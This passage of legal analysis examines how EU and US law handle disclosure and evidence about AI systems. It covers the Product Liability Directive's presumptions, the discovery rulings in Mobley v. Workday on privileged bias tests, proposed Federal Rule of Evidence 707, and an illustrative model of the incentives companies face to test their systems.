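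Another limit of the presumption is that a company facing an €80,000 claim may prefer to lose the case rather than disclose its test files. The patient would get her money, but other hospitals would not learn how often the software misses heart attacks in women. The directive requires countries to publish their appeal courts' final judgments in these cases, but this helps only if a case reaches such a judgment.

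### National laws at the deadline

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8. A program already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, and companies and claimants will probably argue over whether a later update was large enough to make it a new product.

Germany's revised Product Liability Act will cover apps and AI systems from December 9. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026) calls it the country's first major product liability reform since 1989. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026).

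Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its consultation on a draft ended on November 12, and the government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until Austria implements the directive, an injured person there cannot rely directly on Article 9 against a company, because an unimplemented directive binds the state and not private parties. Austrian judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and a claimant who loses out might sue the state for the delay.

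DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), a submission from Germany's national chamber of commerce, argued that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It said companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from claimants fishing for evidence, and it asked for procedural safeguards for trade secrets. The directive addresses much of the concern about fishing by requiring a plausible claim before disclosure, and it lets judges protect trade secrets. The objection about documentation is stronger, at least for small companies whose software is not high-risk and that would not otherwise keep such files.

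### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let people harmed by high-risk AI ask a court to order disclosure even before they sued, and it could have covered discrimination in hiring. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so a rejected job applicant in Europe has to rely on national procedure and the right to an explanation.

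*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer overlooks the difference between the AI Act and liability law. Regulators can fine a company under the Act, but it gives an injured person no claim for compensation and no right to the company's evidence.

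### American duties to keep records

No general federal law makes companies document their AI systems, but employment law covers many of the relevant records. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, compared with one year under the general federal rule for hiring records. The data include the tool's inputs and outputs and anything used to customize it for that employer. Once an employer learns of a formal complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

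The California regulations also make bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. A court can consider whether the employer did any testing, how recent and how good it was, the results, and how the employer responded to them.

Federal guidelines on hiring tests allow agencies to infer that an employer's selection process harmed a group if the employer has not kept the required data on adverse impact and employs fewer members of that group than the labor market would suggest. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that plaintiffs may ask for the same inference, and that keeping only the application forms is not enough. The threat may soon weaken, because these appear to be the guidelines the EEOC is close to rescinding.

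Apart from these specific rules, anyone who reasonably expects a federal lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. A judge works through it in order:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the record when it disappeared?
2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the record or replace it from another source?
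4. If so, did the loss harm the other side? The judge may then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record? Only then may the judge draw an adverse inference (presume that the record was unfavorable), tell the jury it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

The intent requirement matters for AI systems because companies can lose evidence through ordinary updates. If an employer replaces its screening model every month and keeps no old versions, an applicant who sues in the fall cannot test the model that rejected her in the spring. Unless she can show intent, the judge may let her tell the jury about the loss but cannot presume that the old model was biased.

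| What happened to the record | What a court or agency may do |
|---|---|
| EU product claim: the defendant fails to disclose it | Presume a defect, unless the defendant proves otherwise |
| US federal court: a party disobeys an order to produce it | Treat the disputed facts as proved, among other sanctions |
| US federal court: a party loses it carelessly | Repair the harm, without presuming what the record contained |
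| US federal court: a party destroys it to deprive the other side | Draw an adverse inference or end the case |
| US hiring: the employer kept no adverse-impact data | Infer adverse impact, under the current federal guidelines |

An affected party can improve the odds that records are kept by sending an early letter that names the decision and its date and asks the company to preserve the model version, cut-offs, hidden instructions and logs. The company can then hardly claim that it did not expect a dispute. An employer that receives such a letter should pass the demand on to its vendor, which may hold the only copy of the model.

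### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2025 a federal court in California let the age claim proceed as a preliminary nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

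The first dispute over secrecy concerned Workday's customers. Applicants needed to know which employers had used the AI features, but Workday objected that disclosing its customer list could hurt its competitive position. Judge Rita Lin accepted that disclosing the general list could be prejudicial. She let Workday give a list of the employers that had enabled AI features to an outside administrator, who would check which applicants qualified, as HR Dive reported in August 2025. An intermediary was enough because the applicants only needed to find out whether they qualified.

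The plaintiffs then asked for material that would show how the tools treated people. In an order filed on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on four requests:

| Request | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-test data, code and results | Denied | Attorney-client privilege |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Denied | Plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it |
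| Workday's own workforce reports to federal agencies | Granted | Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring |
| Data that identified applicants | Moot | Plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need the names |

The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications with a lawyer, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code for the bias tests. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a law firm's newsletter for defense lawyers, reports that Workday's in-house counsel responded in a detailed declaration. Counsel said that Workday's lawyers had chosen which data to test, that the tests were done for legal advice rather than business purposes, and that Workday had never sent the results to a regulator.

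Beeler found that this was "more than mere direction by its attorneys". She relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 federal decision from Georgia, which held that raw data are not privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. The editor's note introducing Favro's *AI Governance* summarizes Beeler's ruling as protecting data "generated at counsel's direction", but on her reasoning direction alone would not have been enough.

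Beeler's reasoning fits the choice of data better than the results. If a test found that a tool recommended 30 percent of applicants over 40 and 45 percent of younger ones, a reader would learn much about the tool from those figures but little about the lawyer. Workday could reply that the list of comparisons would show which legal risks worried its lawyers. A judge could address that concern by ordering the company to produce the main results and letting it withhold the rest, but Beeler protected all of it.

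The plaintiffs also argued, unsuccessfully, that Workday had waived the privilege because it had published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests its products for bias, had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and had shown an outside auditor its 2023 test data for Spotlight, a tool that rates how well candidates match a job. Beeler held that Workday did not waive privilege by mentioning "the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" in the fact sheet, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

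A party may not rely on part of a privileged document in court and hide the rest. Workday had not argued in the lawsuit that its tests showed its tools were fair. If it argues this at trial, it risks losing privilege over the data behind the tests. Until then, the applicants suing Workday cannot find out what its bias tests showed, although customers can read that it runs them.

### Applicant data that nobody would hand over

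The plaintiffs could have run their own tests on the applicants' records, but most of those records belonged to the employers. In federal court, a party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract says that the customer owns its content, and Workday stores each customer's data separately. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had control because the contract also lets it produce a customer's data under a court order. Judge Beeler disagreed because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand.

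The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies, some of which told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on the problem. A nationwide claim needs applicant data from many employers, and collecting it one subpoena at a time could cost more than most plaintiffs can afford. Employers can avoid part of this difficulty in their own cases if, as CDF Labor Law advises, they negotiate clear rights to their applicant data, scoring data and any bias test results before they sign with a vendor.

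Workday did have to produce some records, including its EEO-1 reports, which are annual counts of employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity, and its documents for the agency that enforces anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors. Beeler found them relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. But EEO-1 reports contain no ages, and they count Workday's own employees rather than the applicants its software turned down. They therefore cannot show whether the tools disadvantage older applicants, which is the subject of the collective action.

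On June 24, Judge Lin rejected the plaintiffs' request to overturn the order, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The order stands for now, but a district judge reviews a magistrate judge's discovery order only for clear mistakes, and the ruling does not bind other courts. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that two days earlier, Lin had let the plaintiffs' California discrimination claims go ahead because they adequately alleged a link to the state. Workday has since denied all liability.

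### Why privilege is harder to overcome than secrecy

A court can protect a trade secret and still allow testing by limiting access to a few named people. Attorney-client privilege does not allow this compromise, because it protects material from the other side's experts as well as from competitors, however much the experts need it. An applicant's expert might therefore be allowed to read a hiring tool's source code under a protective order, but not to see the vendor's privileged measurement of the tool's bias.

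Access also depends on which legal protection applies. American courts give separate protection to "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. A party can often obtain factual work product by showing substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, but attorney-client privilege has no exception for need. The *Mobley* plaintiffs could have made a respectable argument that they met the work-product test, given their trouble obtaining applicant data.

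Even so, the privilege covers only what the company's lawyers did, not the tool or the raw data. Plaintiffs who obtain both can repeat the test, and their expert can choose comparisons that the company's lawyers avoided.

Records that the law requires are much harder to shield from disclosure, because the company would have to create them whether or not it wanted legal advice. Houston Harbaugh cites *United States v. Richey* (2011), in which a federal appeals court held that material prepared for submission to the tax authority was not privileged. It also warns that rules encouraging routine audits, such as New York City's hiring law and California's regulations, make it easier for plaintiffs to argue that a test had a business purpose. Plaintiffs in an American court could make the same argument about the test reports in the AI Act's technical documentation.

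The newsletter advises companies to keep the two kinds of testing separate, and to avoid citing favorable results in court unless they are willing to produce the data. This is sound advice for a defendant, but it also shows how a company could comply with the law while revealing very little, by running a simple test for the official file and leaving the difficult questions to its lawyers.

### Keeping untested AI output out of a trial

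A judge can also pressure a secretive company without ordering it to disclose anything. If a party offers a system's output as evidence, the judge can exclude the output unless that party shows that the output is reliable. The company may then prefer to allow testing, since customers such as crime laboratories have little use for a tool whose results courts reject.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already sets reliability standards for expert testimony, including testimony that relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer might run a face search and present the result without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output offered without an expert.

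*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft, which would ordinarily require the party offering a system's output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would get reasonable notice.

The note attached to the draft would help testers more than the rule itself. It tells judges to consider:

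- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances;
- which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works.

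A vendor that refuses all outside testing would do badly on this list. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable, although an expert could overcome this with evidence of the system's training and low error rate.

The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to advance the rule. A few public commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee rewrote the draft so heavily that it would need a new round of public comment. It chose to have technology experts examine the draft at its fall meeting before deciding whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg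 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years.

Rule 707 would not have changed several of the earlier cases. It applies to evidence at a federal trial, so it would not cover a face search that New Jersey police used only to find Tybear Miles, or a risk score that a Wisconsin judge considered at sentencing. In *Mobley*, the applicants want to show that the tool's scores were biased. Nobody is offering the scores as proof of who deserved a job, and excluding them would only remove part of the applicants' evidence.

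### Whether disclosure discourages honest testing

A company that tests its own system for bias may produce the best evidence against itself. If courts can order it to hand over the results, it has a reason to test less or record less. This is the main policy argument for rulings like *Mobley*. A simple example shows when the argument holds.

Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its tool discriminates. If the tool does discriminate and the vendor never tests it, damages would reach $10 million. If the vendor tests, it finds the fault and repairs it for $0.5 million, which stops damages at $5 million. Applicants who sue have a 30 percent chance of proving discrimination without the vendor's test results and a 90 percent chance with them. If the law counts a failure to test against the vendor, their chance of winning when it has not tested rises from 30 to 70 percent.

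| The vendor's choice | Expected cost, before the price of the test |
|---|---|
| No test, and no penalty for not testing | 0.20 × 0.30 × $10 million = $0.6 million |
| Test, with privileged results | 0.20 × (0.30 × $5 million + $0.5 million) = $0.4 million |
| Test, with results that a court can order | 0.20 × (0.90 × $5 million + $0.5 million) = $1.0 million |
| No test, and the law counts that against the company | 0.20 × 0.70 × $10 million = $1.4 million |

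With these numbers, a vendor that must disclose its test results but faces no penalty for not testing is better off not testing, because testing costs it $1.0 million and not testing costs it $0.6 million. Privilege solves the problem for future applicants, because the vendor tests and repairs the tool, but applicants who were already rejected still have only a 30 percent chance of proving what happened. Penalizing the vendor for not testing also makes testing worthwhile, and it keeps the evidence available to those rejected applicants.

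The numbers in this example are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. We have little direct evidence of how much testing companies abandon for fear of disclosure, and companies also have other reasons to test, such as customers who ask for results. But the example shows that lawmakers should not introduce a disclosure duty on its own. The presumption in Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive would not apply to a company merely because it has no test results, since it has nothing to disclose. The duty to test has to come from elsewhere, such as the AI Act, and most of that duty will not apply to high-risk systems for at least another year.

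DIHK, in its complaint, predicts that companies will write too much rather than too little. Both could happen at once. A company might fill its official file with careful, uninformative reports while its engineers discuss the real problems by phone. A rule can limit this by specifying what the required tests must report. Demanding error rates for each group, on a named version, with the date and a signature, leaves less room for vague wording than a general duty to document risks. The company could still run further tests through its lawyers, but an applicant's expert would at least have one set of results that the company could not keep privileged.
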